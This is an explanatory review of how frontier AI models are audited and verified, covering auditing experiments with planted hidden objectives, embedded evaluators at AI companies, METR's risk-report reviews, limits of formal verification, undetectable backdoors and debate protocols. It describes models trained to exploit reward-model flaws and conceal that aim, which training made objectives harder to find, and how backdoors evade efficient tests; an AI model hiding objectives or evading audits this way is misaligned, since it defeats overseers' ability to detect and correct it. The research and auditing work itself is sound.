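Looking inside a model doesn't necessarily help anyone correct it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between detecting hazard information inside a model and the model acting on it in its output.

Some faults are in a company's systems rather than in its model, and questioning a public chatbot would not reveal them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reports in its *Updates* that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and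 also found new vulnerabilities.

More access also makes the auditor a more valuable target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A thief who broke into an auditor that kept copies of frontier weights could do much more damage, so auditors have good reason to examine weights on the developer's own machines.

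### Looking for objectives that somebody planted

When an auditor finds nothing wrong, the model may be good or the auditor may have missed a problem. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss problems by planting some in models and asking auditors to find them without saying what they are.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores its replies. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. It began to exploit the rest too, which suggested that it had learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models,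 even by exploiting their flaws. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included attacks through conversation, searches of the training data and tools that identify concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

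These results favour giving auditors more access, but there were only four teams. At 95% confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more.

Later experiments used AI auditors, which can repeat an investigation many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent look for the same planted objective. The agent found it in 13% of single investigations. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

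*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The AI auditor did best with tools that only queried the model, especially those that used other models to generate varied questions. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. These results show that an auditor needs to be able to use the access it gets. They are compatible with those of Marks and colleagues, whose successful teams were people who also had the training data.

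Success in *AuditBench* also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Auditors found it more easily in models trained on documents describing the behaviour than in models trained on examples of it. Extra training to resist discovery made the behaviour even harder to find.

Success rates from experiments with planted objectives are difficult to apply to objectives that nobody planted. A researcher can usually describe a planted objective in a sentence, and the training data may contain documents that spell it out. An objective that emerged by accident might be vague, appear only in unusual situations and have no obvious source in the data. The auditors in these experiments also usually knew that there was something to find, and the researchers could tell them afterwards whether they had found it. In a real audit, nobody can provide that confirmation, so nobody knows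 whether a method that finds 90% of planted objectives would find a similar share of accidental ones.

The experiments are still useful for rejecting methods. A technique that can't find a planted objective deserves little confidence when it finds nothing in a real model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, mainly by examining documents. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A year later, METR had people inside Anthropic.

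Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though the company can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

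Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. An auditor who sees only the finished model has to reconstruct all this from what the company chooses to hand over. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

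OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. A delay matters most when a company is about to release a model, because a warning published after the release may be too late for customers to act on.

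### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models' *misalignment*, a tendency to act on aims their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

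On 20 October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is low-risk whatever its aims, but this conclusion may not hold for a more capable successor.

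METR could not confirm that the models were free of dangerous misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk. This is a problem of soundness, because a test provides little reassurance if it would probably give the same result whether the risk was low or high.

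METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that the embedded team later received, so they assessed the company's account of its evidence without gathering their own. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

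METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered a different section of the same report, on the risks from AI that automates research and development. It drew on much more evidence than the first review, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

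The same day, METR published a companion study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This study was much more heavily redacted. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish those conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

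### Grading an audit

Both the October review and the November assessment could be called "an independent audit of Anthropic", although METR had far more evidence for the second. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes making such differences visible with four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 work on verifiable claims, wrote the paper with a new group of colleagues.

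Level 1 is a time-limited audit of one system, roughly like the outside testing that AI companies already arrange. At higher levels, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Level 4 auditing is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, so that even parties to an international treaty could rely on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The highest levels still need technical work before anyone can use them.

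They also want audits to cover a company's security, its safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally. An audit limited to public products would miss a dangerous model the company never released.

A high audit grade means little if the claim being audited is vague. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that the current interest in verification puts "the cart before the horse", because AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. No company makes public claims that cover all the important questions, and there are no settled methods for answering them. For now, Cotra would rather outside investigators gather new evidence, as scientists do, than check a company's claims one by one.

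Konrad and colleagues start from the use of a model instead of its developer. They compare AI with surgery. A hospital doesn't need a theory of how a surgeon's brain works, but it does need evidence of competence at particular operations, a record of outcomes and a way to stop the surgeon from operating. In May 2026 they proposed a measure called *verification coverage*, which records whether six such protections exist for a particular use of AI. For the hospital's drug-advice service, these would be:

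- **Domain coverage.** Most real questions are about the drug interactions the service is authorised to handle, not about, say, chest pain.
- **Verifier strength.** Somebody, such as a pharmacist, can check the answers.
- **Monitoring maturity.** The hospital has a statistically valid plan for spotting failures after launch.
- **Accountability clarity.** A named person or organisation is responsible.
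- **Contestability.** A patient can get reasons for the advice and challenge it.
- **Revocation readiness.** The hospital has decided in advance what would make it withdraw the service, and who would make that decision.

Each protection scores 1 if it exists and is sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The result is the lowest score. If the hospital has everything except a monitoring plan, its result is 0 and it should not launch the service, even though its average is 83%. A result of 1 only allows the hospital to consider launching, because someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

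The rule is demanding. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 62 had documents containing a prospective study of performance after release. They also rate how well existing institutions in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice provide the six protections, and they give each field a "low" rating for at least one. The ratings are illustrative, but they suggest that a strict version of the rule would block many systems already in use.

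One objection is that such scores create false precision. Konrad and colleagues answer that institutions should always publish all six scores, and that nobody can hide a missing protection by improving another. This addresses misleading averages but not poor-quality protections. For example, an assessor who looked only at the documents would give a 1 to a hospital's well-documented monitoring plan even if nobody followed it.

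### Does an audit only move the trust?

A hospital that relies on METR's judgement of Anthropic has to trust METR. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues against such trust in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

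METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

Another conflict of interest arises when a developer pays its evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found widespread doubts about evaluators' independence and the science they rely on.

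Outsiders can check an auditor more easily than they can check an AI company. They can find out who pays it, where its staff work and what access it had, and they can look for cases in which it disagreed with the company. For example, METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that an earlier set of models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish this, but one critical review doesn't prove that METR is always tough enough.

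Publication is the most important of these checks. Cotra argues that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other people can reach their own conclusions and notice which evaluators are too friendly to developers. The November assessment falls well short of this, although its table shows outsiders roughly what is missing.

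A company can also change its own report after an auditor has read it. In March, METR (2026) addressed this problem in its review of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It described the differences and promised to update its review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinion.

Commitments could help with redacted evidence. METR could publish one covering everything it saw, as the accountant does in the tax example. If Anthropic later released the evidence, or a court obtained it, anyone with access could check whether it had been altered. Until then, a second evaluator with no ties to METR could examine the same evidence and publish its own conclusion. The evaluators should also record the commitment to the model itself, as the laboratory that tested the hospital's model did.

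None of this answers SE Gyges's point about authority. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model, and it is inside the company only because Anthropic invited it. To make embedded evaluators more like bank supervisors, a government would have to give them a legal right to stay and give somebody the power to act on what they find.

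## Why a model's general behaviour cannot yet be proved safe

An auditor can't rule out rare failures even after 10,000 safe answers in a row. A neural network is a program, and proofs of behaviour now exist for some other programs, so the hospital might ask for a proof that its model will never tell a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe.

Nobody can yet prove that leading language models will behave safely in general. Researchers can prove facts about some neural networks, but those networks are much smaller than these models, and the facts are much simpler than general safety. Exact proofs can take far too much computation, and nobody can write down precisely what "harmless" means. Some theorems also rule out certain guarantees altogether, but for a single finished model, the computation required and the lack of a precise definition are bigger obstacles.

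### How a proof can cover every input

A neural network consists of many units. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Take a unit that computes ReLU(2a − b), where a and b can each be any number from 0 to 1. A verifier can't try every pair, but it can track the smallest and largest possible values:

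1. 2a is between 0 and 2.
2. −b is between −1 and 0.
3. 2a − b is therefore between −1 and 2.
4. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the output is between 0 and 2.

This proves that the output never exceeds 2. For a whole network, the verifier computes such ranges layer by layer until it has one for each output. For an image classifier, the input ranges might allow every pixel to be slightly lighter or darker, and the property to prove might be that "stop sign" always scores higher than any other label.

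The ranges a verifier computes are often wider than they need to be. Suppose two units both output x, which is between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each unit's range computes a range of −1 to 1. This range is sound because it contains the true answer, but it's too wide to prove that the result stays below 0.5. In a deep network, the ranges can widen from layer to layer until the final one is useless.

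One remedy is to record where each value came from. If the verifier writes x as 0.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1, both units have the same expression and the subtraction gives exactly 0. Shapes described by shared terms like e are called *zonotopes*, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls them a good compromise between speed and precision. Multiplying them by weights and adding them loses no precision, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. But the verifier usually has to approximate at any ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative.

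Another remedy is to split the problem. If the verifier cuts the range of x into ten equal pieces and treats each one separately, the difference is between −0.1 and 0.1 in every piece, which proves that it stays below 0.5. The verifier can also treat positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases, because ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero.

A verifier may prove that a model has a property, find an input that breaks the property, or stop without an answer. If it stops without an answer, the property may still hold. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns against treating a failed search for a bad input as proof that the property holds.

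### What current tools can prove

Developers of these verifiers compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182, so it settled about 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers built with Claude Code in two months, came a close second.

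The problems cover a wide range of networks:

| Network | Number of weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for questions to a chatbot | About 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its label |
| Collision-avoidance system for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules about the turns it advises |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to one of 255 brightness steps doesn't change the label |
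| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing anything from one pixel to all of them, within set limits, doesn't change the label |

The tools have improved a lot on the aircraft problems. Some originally took days, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each. But we shouldn't expect a 94% success rate on other networks, because the competitors propose the problems and vote on which ones count.

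Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One set of verification problems uses image classifiers trained to resist small changes to an image. One of these networks labelled 57% of ordinary test images correctly, but the verifier could guarantee the right label under the larger changes tested for only 35%.

The verifiers make mistakes too. One tool gave 955 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, partly because of a last-minute bug, and even the winner had one. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually supply a proof that a separate program can check, as AI systems do for Lean. Many verifiers also use exact arithmetic, while the network rounds its numbers, so a property that the verifier finds to hold by a tiny margin may fail when the network runs.

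Llama 4 Maverick, the model in FlashProve's main test, has 400 billion weights, about 2,900 times as many as VGG-16. The vision transformers are a closer comparison because language models are also transformers, and Maverick is over five million times their size. Each image proof also covers only one picture and its near neighbours, and nobody has proved that VGG-16 recognises cats in general.

### Proofs based on how a network works

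A prover can also work out how the network solves its task and build a proof on that explanation, instead of tracking ranges through every unit. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained tiny transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then used 102 strategies to prove a minimum accuracy for them. Trying every possible list gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. Proofs that used an explanation of the network could be much shorter, and a more faithful explanation made it possible to prove a higher minimum. The main difficulty was that small errors with no obvious pattern added up across the parts of the network.

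Later work has extended to real language models, though only old or small ones. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in GPT-2, which has 124 million weights in its smallest version. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which other words it draws on when processing a word. Earlier researchers had classified two of these heads as doing the same job, detecting repeated names. Zhang and colleagues proved that one of them would still focus most on the same word in all 60 test sentences if the numbers representing the words changed slightly. They could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

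These changes were too small to turn any word into another. By the paper's calibration, even changes four times as large cover at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, each example took about 45 minutes. The results that span several layers are not strict proofs, because they rely on an error estimate from samples, with a safety margin added.

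An explanation of a network can also be wrong. Researchers often study a layer through a simpler stand-in network trained to imitate it. In an example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), the stand-in's most active features indicate that a request is about growing a pathogen, but after a minor change of wording they indicate workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those features would block the first version and allow the second.

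Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far a stand-in for a layer of GPT-2 can differ from that layer. Retraining one stand-in reduced its limit by about 90%, but they could still guarantee for only two or three of its top 20 features that the feature would survive rewording. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

### The cost of an exact answer

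In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given range breaks a simple numerical property. Running the network on an input quickly shows whether it breaks the property. But a method that could always find such an input quickly, if one exists, would also give fast solutions to many other problems, such as many kinds of scheduling, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

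One set of competition problems turns logic puzzles into small ReLU networks, with each input standing for a statement that may be true or false. Each network has a bad input exactly when its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that always checked these networks quickly would also solve the puzzles quickly.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one whose input could be positive or negative gives the verifier two cases, so 50 of them can give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Good verifiers rule out most of these at once, which is how they settle so many competition problems. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify.

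It is harder to show that a network is safe than that it is unsafe, because a single bad input proves it unsafe, while there may be no short proof that no bad input exists. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a similar result for checking whether an AI's behaviour meets a strict safety requirement, but notes that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

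### There is no formula for "harmless"

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would need an exact statement to prove. The hospital might start with a rule that if a question mentions warfarin, the reply must not contain both "ibuprofen" and "safe". This rule blocks the correct reply that ibuprofen is not safe, and allows "Advil is fine". A longer rule could list brand names and misspellings, but it would still miss a dangerous reply in Turkish, or one that is harmless to most people but dangerous to a patient who mentioned an ulcer earlier.

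Software also has a gap between what people want and what they specify, but programmers can at least define a crash. Whether a model's output is harmless depends on what the words mean, who reads them and what that person does next, and a formula over tokens contains none of this information.

For the chatbot classifier in the competition, whose data comes partly from medical questions, researchers use numbers to stand in for the meaning of sentences. A language model turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, and the researchers draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. But the box may leave out other rewordings and include sentences with different meanings. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

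Another option is to let a second network define harm, and to prove that the first never produces anything the second would reject. The proof would be only as good as the second network's classifications, and there is no formula for what that network should reject either.

Joseph Sifakis, who shared a Turing Award for work on automatic verification, complains in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that public and private bodies publish requirements for "responsible" or "aligned" AI but no methods for testing whether a system meets them.

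### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. This applies to "never gives harmful advice", but not to "has fewer than 100 lines", which concerns how the code is written and can be checked by counting.

The theorem follows from the fact that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Suppose a program runs a complicated but harmless calculation and then gives harmful advice. The program is harmful if and only if the calculation stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs could therefore decide whether any calculation stops, which is impossible.

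Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proving that a particular program is safe, as Anthropic and Theorem did for programs from 123 libraries. It also allows a verifier that is always right when it gives a definite answer but sometimes returns "don't know", as the network verifiers do.

A finished model has fixed weights, limited precision, and a maximum length for its input and reply. It can therefore receive only a finite number of prompts, and a computer could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Trying them all would take too much computation, and there is no definition of harm to check the replies against.

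Rice's theorem matters more when the model is only part of a larger system, such as an AI agent that can write and run programs. The agent could run almost any program, so a guarantee about its behaviour has to cover those programs too.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify an AGI's safety infallibly, completely and within a practical time. It assumes that an AGI can carry out any computation and keep rewriting itself without limit. If the AGI's inputs are unlimited, the result follows from Rice's theorem.

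For finite machines, Gumbau Mezquita's paper relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. A safety rule may therefore be impossible to certify for all finite machines at once. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any single machine, though it may take too long to be practical.

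The paper also claims that even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next rewrite. The theorem behind this claim makes several assumptions:

- A computable rule determines each rewrite.
- The new system's behaviour depends only on the old one's behaviour, not on how its code is written.
- The rule makes at least one safe system unsafe.
- A system that never answers counts as unsafe and remains unsafe.

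But the theorem is weaker than the claim, because it shows only that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a rewrite leaves its safety unchanged. In the paper's example, a program counts as "safe" if it answers every input, and the rewritten program answers at most one input, so it is never safe. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe therefore knows that the next one won't be, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether the current version is safe.

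The claim holds for some other rules. If a rewrite makes a system harmful only when some calculation eventually stops, predicting the rewrite's effect means solving the halting problem. However, a developer can refuse any rewrite whose effect they can't predict.

Another theorem in the paper covers checkers that test a system on a finite set of inputs and approve it if it behaves well on them. For every such checker, there is a sequence of unsafe systems that it always approves. The theorem assumes that the systems' builder knows in advance which inputs the checker will try. Secret random tests would catch a system that fails often, but could still miss one that fails rarely.

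### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A different result concerns AI systems that do the verifying. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, give strict definitions of three properties:

- An *accurate* system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A *human-level* system has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

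It can be proved that no AI system is accurate, trusted by people, and able to reach every conclusion those people can prove. For any accurate system that people trust, there is a program that those people can prove always stops, but the system can never conclude that it does. The program refers to the system, and the people's proof assumes that the system is accurate, so somebody who doesn't trust the system can't use that proof.

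Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for deciding whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that the system always finishes and never enters such a state itself. A time limit doesn't help either. For any number of steps, some program has a short proof that it won't stop within that many steps, but the system can't establish this without running for almost as long itself.

These results are less damaging than they seem. A single unsolved problem is enough to stop a system from counting as "human-level", but Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system could still solve a vast number of others. It makes little difference to a hospital if its verifier returns "don't know" for a program that refers to the verifier itself.

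### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The most practical of the theorems concerns a dishonest developer. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of the GKR protocol, and three colleagues proved it in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor lets somebody with a secret key change a model's answer by making a small change to the input. The paper has two main results, both for classifiers:

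- **If the auditor can only query the model.** Assuming that secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier. No efficient test is likely to find even one input on which the altered version differs from the original.
- **If the auditor has the weights and training data.** For certain simple training methods, and assuming that particular mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish a model with a backdoor from an honest one.

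The second result doesn't cover the way companies train large language models. Neither result rules out an exhaustive search, which isn't efficient.

The second result also creates a problem for honest developers. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored model as backdoor-free. If an efficient verifier did this and also regularly certified honest models, its verdicts could be used to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. Such a verifier can therefore certify almost no honest models unless their developers supply evidence beyond the weights and data.

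Evidence about training could fill this gap. The theorem assumes the dishonest developer can choose the random numbers used in training. If those numbers came from a public lottery, and the developer proved that it had used them and followed the agreed procedure, it could no longer plant the backdoor that way.

### Which replies answer which theorem

People who think that useful guarantees are still possible usually propose one of four approaches. None of them answers every theorem:

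| Theorem | Build the system to be provable | Limit its running time | Prove a narrower property | Check each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Yes | Yes, but the cost may be enormous | Not by itself | Yes, unless the output is itself a program |
| Self-rewriting systems (Gumbau Mezquita) | Yes, if every rewrite needs a proof | Only for one version at a time | Not by itself | Yes, where a check exists |
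| Accurate, trusted and human-level (Panigrahy and Sharan) | No | No | Only by excluding some problems | No, but it can turn wrong answers into "don't know" |
| Undetectable backdoors (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Yes, if the buyer can check the training | No | Not in general | Yes, where a check exists |

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) combines the first two approaches. It proposes building AI systems only from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. This gets around Rice's theorem because nobody has to judge an arbitrary program. Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite systems can be checked only one at a time, so the guarantee doesn't cover what a system later turns itself into. The objection is fair for a system that rewrites itself freely, but the hospital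 is buying one version and can demand a new check before each update.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), for example, describes neural networks for aviation that reproduce tables of correct decisions. A computer compares the network with the tables at every input on a finite grid and stores each deviation, so no error on the grid is missed. This works because the tables already specify the right decisions, but nobody has such a table for conversation.

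Rice's theorem still applies when the property is narrow. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever prints "ibuprofen", just as none can decide whether it is harmless. But a narrow property is much easier to specify and sometimes easier to prove. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, seeks a guaranteed limit on the probability of rare unsafe behaviour, rather than a proof that it never happens.

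Narrow proofs also don't always combine into a broad one, as *CAGE* (2026) shows for AI agents that use tools. Suppose an agent reads that a patient is due 9 milligrams of a drug, and the patient's safe limit is 10. One proof shows that the dose is safe even if the reading is 0.8 milligrams too low. Another shows that 9 milligrams is safe even if the agent has confused the patient with a frailer one, whose limit is 9.5. If both errors happen, the frailer patient gets 9.8 milligrams, which is too much.

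Checking each output avoids the need to prove anything about the model. If a tax calculation comes with a valid proof, it doesn't matter whether the model has a backdoor or has modified itself. If the output is a program, Rice's theorem applies again, but the verifier can require the program to come with a proof too.

The approach works only where somebody has a suitable check. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tested a certificate that covers how sensitive a system is to edits in its text. The condition the certificate depends on held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. A pharmacist who knows the answer or can look it up can check the reply about warfarin. Checking becomes much harder when the model can answer a question better than anyone available to check its answer.

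## How a weaker checker can question a stronger system

Suppose the hospital asks an AI that knows more medicine than any of the doctors to plan the treatment of a patient with six illnesses. The doctors can't check the plan by working out a better one, but they can question the AI. Questioning can sometimes expose a lie even when the liar is far more capable than the questioner.

### Two balls and a colour-blind verifier

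A colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him. A friend says that one is red and the other green. To test this, the man hides the balls behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and brings them out again. The friend must say whether the man swapped them.

If the colours differ, she answers correctly every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, so her chance of passing is 1 in 2 for each round and 2⁻ᵏ for *k* rounds, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. The coin tosses must stay secret, because a bluffer who knew them would always pass. The man never learns which ball is red.

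*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an *interactive proof* as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier.

A theorem from around 1990, IP = PSPACE, establishes how much a fast verifier can check this way. The problems that have interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). One example is working out who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. A computer may have to examine an astronomical number of games, but it only has to remember one line of play at a time. A prover that has done this work can convince a fast verifier of the result, even though the verifier could never do the work itself.

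However, the prover may need enormous computing power, and the question must be completely formal. Whether a treatment plan is humane is not a formal question, because it depends on human judgement. Theorists represent that judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE no longer holds when computations can consult such a box.

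Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. A single bad clause makes the contract unacceptable, and it could be anywhere, so the verifier has to ask the lawyer about all of them.

Chen and colleagues found a way around this for questions where the verdict would stay the same even if a few of the human answers were wrong. Suppose a prover would have to falsify more than 1% of the human answers to change the verdict. If it did, checking 300 answers at random would expose at least one false answer about 95% of the time. Their protocols also require the prover to show that it asked the right questions.

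Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making some tasks more tolerant of mistakes by asking several people each question. This wouldn't help with a contract that has one bad clause, because the prover could lie about every answer concerning that clause. Lawyers can't ignore a few bad clauses, since, as the researchers note, misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

### Adding an opponent

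*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI to find mistakes in the first one's answer. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. A developer would train a model by having it debate itself and rewarding the winning side.

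In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the argument ends, rather than compare everything about the two places.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. They do prove that perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE in front of a fast judge.

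Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. If she says 95 and 75, Bob points to the upper half, which has 73. They keep halving the part they disagree about, as in the disputes between computing providers, until it is a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Chen and colleagues note that the debate theorem, unlike IP = PSPACE, still holds when the judge is a black box.

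The theorem lets both debaters use unlimited computing power, but real systems can't, and an honest debater might need far more of it than a dishonest one. *Doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) deals with this by making one AI write out its whole argument step by step. A second AI points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that step. The honest side can win with a practical amount of computing power, even if its opponent has an unlimited amount. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person could settle a dispute about a whole contract by reading a few sentences.

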